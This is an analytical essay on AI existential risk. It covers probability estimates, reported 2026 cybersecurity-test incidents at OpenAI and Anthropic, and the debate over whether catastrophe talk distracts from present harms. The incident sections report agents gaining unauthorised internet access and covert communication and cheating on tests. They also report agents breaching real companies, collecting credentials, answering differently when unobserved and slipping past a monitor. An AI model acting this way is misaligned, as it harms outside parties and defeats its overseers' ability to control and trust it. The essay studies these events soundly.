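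### Doubts about self-improvement and power-seeking

Many of the shortest timelines rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave an even chance that the argument for such an explosion of progress was broadly correct. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded on 2 July, Ord said he thought an explosion credible but unlikely. Writing code may not be the main limit on AI research, because researchers also have to choose which experiments to run, notice important conceptual problems and invent new designs. Ord thought AI systems had not yet shown that they could do these things. Even if AI could replace researchers entirely, progress might level off as the remaining problems became harder.

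New results could overturn Ord's judgment about what AI systems can't do sooner than any other part of his case. He also thinks a short burst of self-improvement would be dangerous even without an intelligence explosion. AI might speed up work on capabilities more than work on safety. A model with bad goals could pass them on to the model it helps design. If five years of progress happened in one, people could miss the small failures they would otherwise learn from, and the company that started first could gain an overwhelming lead.

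David Thorstad questions whether advanced AI would try to take power at all. His paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that power would be useful for many different goals. The second, which is stronger, is that many AI systems would pursue power. The argument for catastrophe needs the third and strongest claim, that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded. Thorstad gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

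Thorstad accepts that training can produce odd goals. In one experiment, a simple agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head. But he finds no example of a goal bad enough to support the argument for catastrophe, and he expects systems trained on vast amounts of human writing to understand what people mean. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to find a cancer cure sooner, it refused. However, a model's answer in a chat is weak evidence of what an agent would do with a task and a score to maximise. Thorstad has shown a gap in the argument that AI will seek power, but he has not shown that AI will be safe.

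An estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith helps show how much the gap matters. In 2021 he divided the argument into six steps. By 2070, powerful AI agents become feasible, people have strong incentives to build them, safe ones are much harder to build than attractive but misaligned ones, some of the misaligned ones seek power on a large scale, this ends in the disempowerment of all humanity, and that is a catastrophe. He gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones held:

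0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5 percent

A reader persuaded by Thorstad might cut the fourth number from 65 percent to 5, which would lower the total to about 0.4 percent. Carlsmith had raised his own total to more than 10 percent by 2022. Multiplying the six numbers helps show where people disagree, but each number is a guess, and the total is no more reliable than they are.

### Whether the numbers are good enough for policy

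Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't use estimates of AI extinction risk at all. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of millions of earlier drivers. For extinction by AI, nobody has comparable past cases or a physical model like the one for asteroids, so only personal judgment is left. Narayanan and Kapoor call presenting that judgment as a number "pseudo-quantification". Bareis and colleagues made a similar complaint about academic papers.

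Forecasts of human extinction are harder to check against results than most forecasts. Nobody would be left to check them after an extinction, and a decade of survival does little to distinguish even very different estimates. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 1 percent a year and another at 0.01 percent. The first gives ten years without extinction a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, and the second about 99.9 percent. Surviving those ten years would favour the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.1, although their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

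Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that numbers make forecasters accountable, because people can track who is consistently right about the progress of AI. This is a fair defence of short-range forecasts, but it helps less with forecasts of extinction, unless skill at the first carries over to the second. Automated forecasting has a similar limit. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that by late 2026 AI forecasters matched or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, however, they had done significantly worse on the conditional questions that governments most need answered, such as how a policy would change a risk.

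A more basic reply is that doing nothing also relies on an estimate. AI Impacts describes policy decisions as bets on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes the guesses down, and *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) makes the same point about decisions in general. A government that leaves AI development alone because the risk is speculative acts as though the risk were small or it could do nothing useful about it. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast when they say that restrictive policies are likely to increase existential risk.

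The reply doesn't make the estimates more reliable. If 5 percent is a poor guess, so is zero, and a government has no obligation to act on either. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good whether the risk is large or negligible, and such policies can be justified with much rougher estimates than expensive restrictions can. AI Impacts accepts that its own figures are rough, and thinks people should respond with urgent, more careful analysis instead of acting on the exact values.

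### Combining estimates that disagree

Anyone who uses the estimates has to decide how to combine them. If half the experts in a group put the risk of extinction at 0.1 percent and the other half put it at 20 percent, close to the split that Rosenberg and colleagues found, the ordinary average is about 10 percent.

Another method averages the odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 0.1 percent is odds of about 0.001, and 20 percent is odds of 0.25. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

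√(0.001 × 0.25) ≈ 0.016

Odds of 0.016 correspond to a probability of about 1.6 percent. The same opinions have produced an answer six times lower.

Each method suits a different situation. If one half of the experts is right and nobody can tell which, there is a 50 percent chance that the risk is 20 percent, and the ordinary average is correct. If all the experts are reading the same evidence with random errors, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean makes more sense. But the geometric mean is very sensitive to low estimates. If the sceptics said one in a million instead of 0.1 percent, it would fall to 0.05 percent, while the ordinary average would hardly change, and if even one expert answered zero, the geometric mean would be zero.

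In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates used the geometric approach to estimate a 1.6 percent risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. (The figure matches the example above by coincidence.) The essay was written for a contest whose organisers thought 7 to 35 percent plausible. Bates argued that ordinary averages mislead when estimates span several orders of magnitude, but conceded in the discussion of the essay that there was a reasonable case for them too.

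The choice of method makes no difference to some decisions. Both 10 percent and 1.6 percent are far above the 1 in 8,000 that would justify the research programme, and below the 1 in 8 that would justify a $10 trillion restriction if it removed 1 percent of the risk. The method would matter for a restriction that was justified only if the probability was at least 5 percent.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

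Very low estimates have a further problem, which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg describe in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When an argument concludes that a disaster has a one in a billion chance, that is the chance if the argument is sound. The argument might contain a false assumption or a mistake in the calculation. Suppose it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the risk would be 1 percent if it were. The total risk is:

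(0.999 × 1/1,000,000,000) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 1 in 100,000

This is 10,000 times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Such flaws occur even in careful work. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, expected an explosion of about 6 megatons. It reached 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

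The correction also applies to pessimistic arguments. If an argument makes catastrophe 99 percent certain but has a 30 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5 percent if it were flawed, the total risk is about 71 percent. The calculation doesn't show that every risk is substantial. The 1 percent in the first example is a judgment, and if the risk given a flawed argument were one in a million, the total would be only about two in a billion.

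### What "unlikely" can mean

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls an outcome "unlikely" if its probability is below 33 percent, and "exceptionally unlikely" only if it is below 1 percent. On that scale, most of the groups' median estimates make an AI catastrophe unlikely, and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent makes it exceptionally unlikely. Their estimate is still 30 times the threshold for the research programme, but it is below the 1 in 80 (1.25 percent) that would justify a $10 trillion restriction removing 10 percent of the risk. The AI experts' 3 percent exceeds both thresholds. The two groups therefore have reason to agree that the subject is worth studying, though they also have reason to disagree about costly restrictions. LeCun's figure of less than 0.01 percent is too low to justify even the research programme.

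So a person can responsibly call loss of control unlikely, provided they name the outcome, the period and a rough probability range. "Far-future" is harder to defend in late 2026, when even a panel with fairly late dates implies about a 1 in 5 chance of AGI by 2039. Someone who says extinction from AI is too unlikely to study is claiming a probability below roughly 1 in 8,000. To claim that, they need to be about 99 percent sure their reasoning is sound, assuming the risk is 1 percent if it isn't.

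## Whether present AI systems show early forms of loss of control

People who put the risk very low often point out that nothing in the catastrophic scenario has happened. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, turned this into a claim that later evidence can test. He was answering two works from earlier that year, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both, as he reads them, assume that AI will improve itself explosively, become superintelligent and then pursue goals that are deadly to people. El Louadi, a researcher at the University of Tunis, wrote on 30 November 2025 that nobody had observed any of the phenomena this would require:

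- sustained recursive self-improvement;
- autonomous strategic awareness, which he doesn't define but which presumably means that a system understands its own situation and plans around it;
- intractable lethal misalignment, meaning deadly goals that developers can't train away.

El Louadi accepted that data up to 2025 could not rule out a later acceleration. He thought scholars should give near-term catastrophe a low probability until "concrete, replicable evidence" appeared. Evidence bearing on each of the phenomena he discussed has emerged in the year since.

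### AI that speeds up AI research

El Louadi gave two main pieces of evidence against self-improvement. The first was that annual spending on AI research grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But no model can score more than 100 on MMLU, and the best models were already near 90, so the gains had to shrink. The second was a graph of AI progress with no bend in it. He had calculated the line from the growth of computing power, using a formula that converts more computing into better performance, so it couldn't show an acceleration that came from anything else.

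Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* analyzes actual test results. On three of its four measures, models that reason at length before answering made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. OpenAI released its first such model in September 2024, so progress probably sped up within the period El Louadi examined. But people designed those models, so the change is not evidence of self-improvement.

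METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is more relevant. After 11 weeks of studying the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR's researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives their range as 1.3 to 3 times. The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. They attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, though they considered that number very uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been only about 1.2 times what it was before.

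AI is contributing to its own improvement, but people still run the process. Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that, in METR's view, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

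A single doubling also can't show whether the process will keep accelerating itself. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to develop and the next takes six. That first year and a half is consistent with two outcomes. If AI assistance gives only a single boost, each later generation will also take six months. If every generation halves the time again, the next ones will take three months, then six weeks, and any number of generations would fit within two years of the start.

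METR's researchers listed further doubts about their estimate. Their tests cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years they used for comparison. Staff who answered informal polls thought the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and a gain in one person's speed may not speed up the company equally. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work.

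Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That is a reasonable motive if acceleration is dangerous, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. El Louadi's point that nobody has shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement still holds, but it is less reassuring than when he wrote.

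### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened in July 2026 when the company tested how well several of its models could attack software. The models had fewer safeguards than the versions customers use, because the purpose was to find out what they could do. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, which ran as many separate agents, each with its own task. OpenAI had not given the agents internet access or a way to communicate, but they found ways to get both. They left one another messages, divided up the work and went looking for test answers on other companies' systems.

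Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In the following days they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products.

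OpenAI could have noticed much earlier. An agent left the first message on 12 May, during training. One team saw some of this behaviour in late May, but the managers who dealt with an outage the agents caused in early July didn't know how significant it was and let the tests resume. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the two events on 20 July and went public on 21 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

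The agents were trying to do well on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Most agents had already got the correct answer by cheating, but they went on attacking because they believed the grading software would also check how they had found it. The software did not check this, so the further attacks did not improve their scores.

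Some agents drifted further and stopped working on their own tasks to collect passwords and access, because these might be useful to the group. This is a small example of the shared intermediate goals that the paperclip story assumes. Unlike in the story, the agents were careless about everything except the test and often got in one another's way.

Other agents refused to take part. Some left after describing the activity as unethical, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. One hesitated because Hugging Face was a real company outside its task, then continued when another agent posted a go-ahead that no person had authorised. OpenAI later found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT. The company also calculated that its current monitoring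 would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

These findings are good evidence that ordinary precautions would have helped a great deal. They are weaker evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI tested its monitoring against an attack it already understood. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated separately, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so they did not review the weeks in which staff missed the warning signs.

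### Four intrusions at Anthropic

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had also broken into real companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner. As at OpenAI, the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking.

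| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one | Recognised that the company was real and continued, in all four runs | Took login details and reached several hundred rows of company data |
| Mythos 5 | Published harmful code in a public software library | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation | 15 systems ran the code, and the model entered a security company's systems |
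| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped | Unauthorised access to that company's systems |

Neither of the two affected companies that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the activity. A fourth incident, from January 2026, came to light in August. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported the incident on 10 September.

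In July Anthropic attributed the incidents mostly to the faulty set-up, saying the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they found was part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation in September because its researchers had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. A closer look showed that the models themselves were also at fault: they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and they accepted the risk of serious harm to finish a task. The correction makes Anthropic's account more credible, because the first version was more flattering to its product. It also shows why readers should be careful with any company's first account of an incident.

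Even so, the September assessment found no sign that the agents pursued goals beyond the assigned task, worked together or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack.

These cases are hard to turn into a rate. In its first search, Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found six that involved an intrusion, about 1 in 23,500. In its second, it checked about 481 million records and found seven, about 1 in 69 million. The second rate is much lower mainly because Anthropic included a lot of training and testing unrelated to hacking. Neither rate can be used to predict what a model would do when a task is impossible and it can reach a real system.

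### Awareness and misalignment

Mythos 5 provides the most interesting evidence on strategic awareness. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model at different points in the incident and changed what it could see. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it mention possible harm more often, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers questioned it afterwards, it admitted possible harm more readily if they told it no outside observer would see the answer.

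A system that gives different answers depending on who will read them has at least some of the awareness that El Louadi thought was missing. But these models, though they made elaborate plans, were also badly wrong about their situation. Mythos 5 took the 2026 date as proof that its surroundings were fake, and OpenAI's agents attacked a company to satisfy a check that didn't exist. Such poor understanding gives some protection against a system that means to deceive people, but not against one that does damage by mistake.

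Nobody died, and none of the systems seems to have been trying to hurt anyone, so no incident yet fits El Louadi's description of misalignment as "lethal". It is less clear whether the problem is intractable. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30 percent figure may overstate how often they would act this way against a real company. The figure may instead be too low if they behave better when they think they are being tested.

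The fall from 80 to 30 percent suggests that training can reduce such behaviour, but it is much smaller than the decline El Louadi describes. He claims, without citing a source, that catastrophic failure rates had been falling "by orders of magnitude year after year". Anthropic never found a single cause of Mythos 5's slanted reasoning, and its pre-release checks had not shown how serious the problem was. One of its newer monitoring systems would also have missed the incident, because it accepted the model's written argument that nothing was real. At OpenAI, unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI has since changed its training to reward agents for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible, but whether this works will not be clear until there are new models.

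### How much control people lost

OpenAI lost control of its agents for part of July because it could not correct or stop an attack it did not know about. But the company began shutting down the tests the day its alarm went off, and it describes no attempt by the agents to resist. On Stix and colleagues' proposed scale, the harm was closer to a deviation than to bounded loss of control, because the people involved contained it within days and the damage was modest.

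In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged certain AI capabilities too weak for loss of control. The summer's incidents suggest that some of these had since advanced, especially hacking and working as a group. They don't suggest that an AI system could have kept going after people decided to stop it. Anthropic found that none of the models in its July incidents had copied itself elsewhere or deliberately tried to escape. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and wrote that today's capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible.

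The evidence is strongest for two of the conditions that the data-centre story depends on, excessive access and weak oversight. It is mixed for mismatched goals, since the agents ignored the limits of their tasks but were still trying to complete them. Every intrusion began in a hacking test. An intrusion by an agent that was booking travel or managing a company's accounts, with its normal safeguards on, would be a much worse sign.

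### Working out what the evidence is worth

El Louadi argued that sixty years without a self-improving machine should make people more sceptical about a catastrophe in the near future. He called this a Bayesian update, which means revising a probability in light of new evidence. The revision depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If the ratio is 1, the observation does not change the probability of the hypothesis.

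Here, the extreme scenario is a live danger if AI is likely to cause a permanent loss of control this century unless people take much stronger precautions. Suppose the chance of seeing no self-improving AI by 2025 was 95 percent if the scenario is a live danger and 100 percent if it isn't. The ratio is 0.95, so the sixty years without such AI are almost no evidence against the danger. Most people who feared such machines expected them later. Even *AI 2027*, one of the works El Louadi was criticising, put superhuman AI two years after its publication.

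The same method works for the Hugging Face intrusion. Suppose there was a 60 percent chance of an incident like it by the end of 2026 if the extreme scenario is a real danger, and a 30 percent chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 60/30, or 2. Someone who initially thought there was a 5 percent chance that the danger is real had odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying the odds by 2 gives 2 to 19, which is a probability of 2/21, or about 9.5 percent.

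All these numbers are illustrative, and the 30 percent matters most. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, thought such a breach was possible with widely available technology, and that his own company's agents had already produced similar results, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026). If he is right, capable software and a careless test were enough to cause the incident, and it was likely whether or not anything worse is coming. But someone who had been confident that AI agents would never attack an outside company should be more surprised.

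| Chance of the intrusion if the danger is live | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | A 5 percent estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 1.1 | 5.4% |
| 60% | 30% | 2 | 9.5% |
| 60% | 10% | 6 | 24% |

Reassuring evidence enters the calculation the same way. Suppose a fall in harmful behaviour like the one between Mythos 5 and the newer models had a 50 percent chance if the danger is real and an 80 percent chance if it isn't. The ratio of those chances is 0.625. Multiplying it by the ratio of 2 for the intrusion gives 1.25, which raises the 5 percent estimate to only about 6.2 percent.

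METR's finding about faster research is probably only weak evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow, with a likelihood ratio a little above 1, because useful tools would speed up research either way.

Anthropic's four incidents do not each justify doubling the odds again, because they share causes with OpenAI's. Both companies trained their models to finish difficult tasks and then gave them hacking exercises with reduced safeguards, so anyone who already knew about OpenAI's agents should have been much less surprised by Anthropic's. Five doublings would multiply the odds by 32 and raise 5 percent to 63 percent. Anthropic's first search also happened only because of OpenAI's disclosure. Meta found previously unknown breaches when it looked too, The Straits Times reports, so a company that has announced nothing may not have searched.

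Some observations would be much stronger evidence, in either direction. If an agent with ordinary safeguards copied itself to outside machines to avoid being replaced, without any researcher prompting it to, that would be hard to explain unless the danger were real. If several generations of more capable models were given impossible tasks and an open route to the internet, and they reliably stopped and reported the problem, that would be good evidence against the danger, provided they couldn't tell it was a test.

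## Whether distant risks take attention from present harms, and how to divide it

The distraction argument is that concern about a future AI catastrophe takes attention or resources away from present harms. AI systems already contribute to biased decisions, fraud, surveillance and job loss, and the people who could reduce these harms have limited time and money. A person can accept that the danger of losing control of AI is real and still think it gets too much attention.

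### The case that it distracts

Critics were making this charge a decade ago. Baum (2016) quoted Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, who called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Nordmann had earlier made a more general version of the point, that ethical concern is scarce.

The argument became prominent in the spring of 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of language models, and Timnit Gebru and three of her co-authors objected. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their complaint that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the letter's sensible recommendations, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media. In *Statement from the listed authors of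 Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they blame the harms of automated systems on the people and corporations that deploy them. They worried partly that if the public thinks of AI as a powerful mind that might turn on humanity, it may forget to ask which company sold a faulty system and who agreed to use it.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made the fullest case two months later, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* Responding to the public statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, they argued that such a priority should be urgent as well as important. If the industry leaders who signed believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. Since they had not, most of them presumably thought runaway AI would need a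 scientific advance that nobody could predict. The paper also argued that AI was already causing harm, and that a "rogue human" with AI's help could probably do anything a rogue AI might do, and do it sooner. Rules written to stop a future rogue AI might also strengthen the companies that proposed them.

Lazar and colleagues also asked why anyone should expect a society to manage the risks of future AI if it won't manage those of today's AI. This is probably their best point, because it gives even someone who cares only about extinction a reason to work on present harms. Their inference from the companies' behaviour is weaker, because a company may keep building something it considers dangerous if it expects competitors to build it anyway. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown in September 2026 while their companies were still developing new models. Lazar and colleagues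 still wanted extreme risks to be part of the discussion, as long as they didn't dominate it.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), argues that work on distant risks and work on present harms can't easily coexist, though in theory each could inform the other. If one side multiplies a small probability of extinction by countless future generations, any present harm, including a violation of someone's rights, counts for almost nothing by comparison. The paper adds that this calculation leaves out slower routes to disaster, such as human rights violations that weaken democracies until they can no longer cooperate against any large threat.

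### The premises one by one

Swoboda and colleagues restated the distraction argument as two premises: that talk of existential risk has four effects, and that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. For each effect, they asked whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

| Claimed effect | Swoboda and colleagues' assessment |
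|---|---|
| More hype about AI and more investment in it | Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and call for self-regulation | Executives are prominent, but they were also prominent in debates over tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. |
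| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | There is little evidence of this. In 2024 Google's chief executive called biased output from its Gemini model "unacceptable". |
| Politicians write laws about future AI | In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. |

They rejected the second premise as a general rule, because attention isn't always zero-sum and a law aimed at present harms may also reduce future risks. But they conceded that some distraction was possible. For example, someone worried about bias might spend money cleaning a model's training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

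Swoboda and colleagues are right that nobody has shown that talk of existential risk causes these effects, but some of their replies are less convincing. Executives had influence before anyone discussed extinction, but warning about it may still have given them a more flattering role in the debate. The California example became weaker a year later, when Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks. One of the paper's co-authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter calling for a pause, so readers have some reason to check the evidence.

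### Experiments on public concern

The most direct test of the argument concerns public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first involved 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

They divided participants at random into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group on existential risks from AI, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their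 impact would be.

The table shows the effect of reading about existential risks on the average rating. Study 1 measured capability, Study 2 measured likelihood and impact, and Study 3 measured all three again.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 or 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
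| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the distraction argument applied here, the last three rows would be negative. The only negative number in them is the 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate risks in Study 2. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests some effects will appear by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It also didn't recur in the larger Study 3, whose results imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4. A fall of 0.42 therefore looks unlikely among Americans, but the researchers didn't repeat the test in Britain. Only the increases in the first row and the +0.18 in the second remained significant after the correction.

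Participants in every group of Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate risks than existential ones, and that the immediate risks were more likely. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that frightening headlines make people forget about bias or job loss. But participants read a few headlines once, and years of coverage might affect them differently. Rating scales also let someone give two risks 8 out of 10 each, but a legislature with time for one AI bill this year, or a foundation with one grant left, has to choose between them.

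### Budgets, research and laws

There is much less evidence about institutions. Swoboda and colleagues rely mainly on a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, which found that organisations working on AI ethics had kept their funding and that Google searches about AI ethics and related harms had held steady or grown as extinction became a more popular topic. This is evidence against a collapse of interest in present harms, but it doesn't rule out distraction. If funding for work on bias rose from $50 million to $80 million, but would have risen to $100 million without the interest in extinction, then that interest cost the work $20 million. Nobody seems to have estimated what would have happened without that interest.

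Loi and colleagues point to $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. That is a large sum for a small field, and it has probably influenced what young researchers choose to study. But Open Philanthropy has its own priorities, which also include global health. If it had not funded AI safety, it might have spent much of the money on malaria or pandemics instead of AI bias.

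They also describe how a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed a specialist with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich was later one of four senators who led the Senate's "Insight Forums" on AI policy. This is evidence of access, but the forums don't seem to have neglected present harms. One of the nine dealt with doomsday scenarios, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also addressed bias, fraud and job displacement along with risks from the most powerful models.

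*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of the British House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it did not rule out catastrophe. The article adds that discussions of immediate harms often overlook poorer countries. For example, misinformation campaigns were doing damage in Kenya before large language models existed.

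After Hoes and Gilardi published their results, Narayanan, who had helped write the 2023 essay on urgency, wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had thought so for over a year. He considered separately whether attention to distant risks distracts individuals and whether it weakens the coalitions that lobby governments about present harms, and he thought the evidence supported neither worry. He thought campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work since Biden's order, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. His judgment carries some weight because he was arguing against his own earlier position, but it is one observer's reading of American politics.

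### Which messages move people

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that talk of extinction is bad at holding people's attention, which suggests that it doesn't draw public concern away from other harms. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans to see which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

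In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. Each respondent saw each message about three times on average. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, unlike the rating scales in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average score and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, they came fourth out of six.

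The test measured what people said would move them, not what they did. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected them with political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Three messages also can't cover everything a campaigner might say about extinction. And a low rank among six themes shows only that people preferred the others, so a low-ranked message could still have an effect.

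Trippenbach and colleagues are themselves worried about catastrophe, and they recommend campaigning on concrete harms partly to reduce that risk. When chatbots contribute to suicides, for example, public anger could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against more extreme dangers. They acknowledge that this might not happen. A government could introduce age limits for chatbots and consider the matter closed, which would do nothing about an AI agent with too much access. A present harm would then have taken attention from a distant risk. A campaign that uses jobs or children to win support for rules against extinction also needs to be open about its purpose, or it will confirm critics' suspicion that people worried about extinction have a hidden agenda.

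### Cooperating without agreeing

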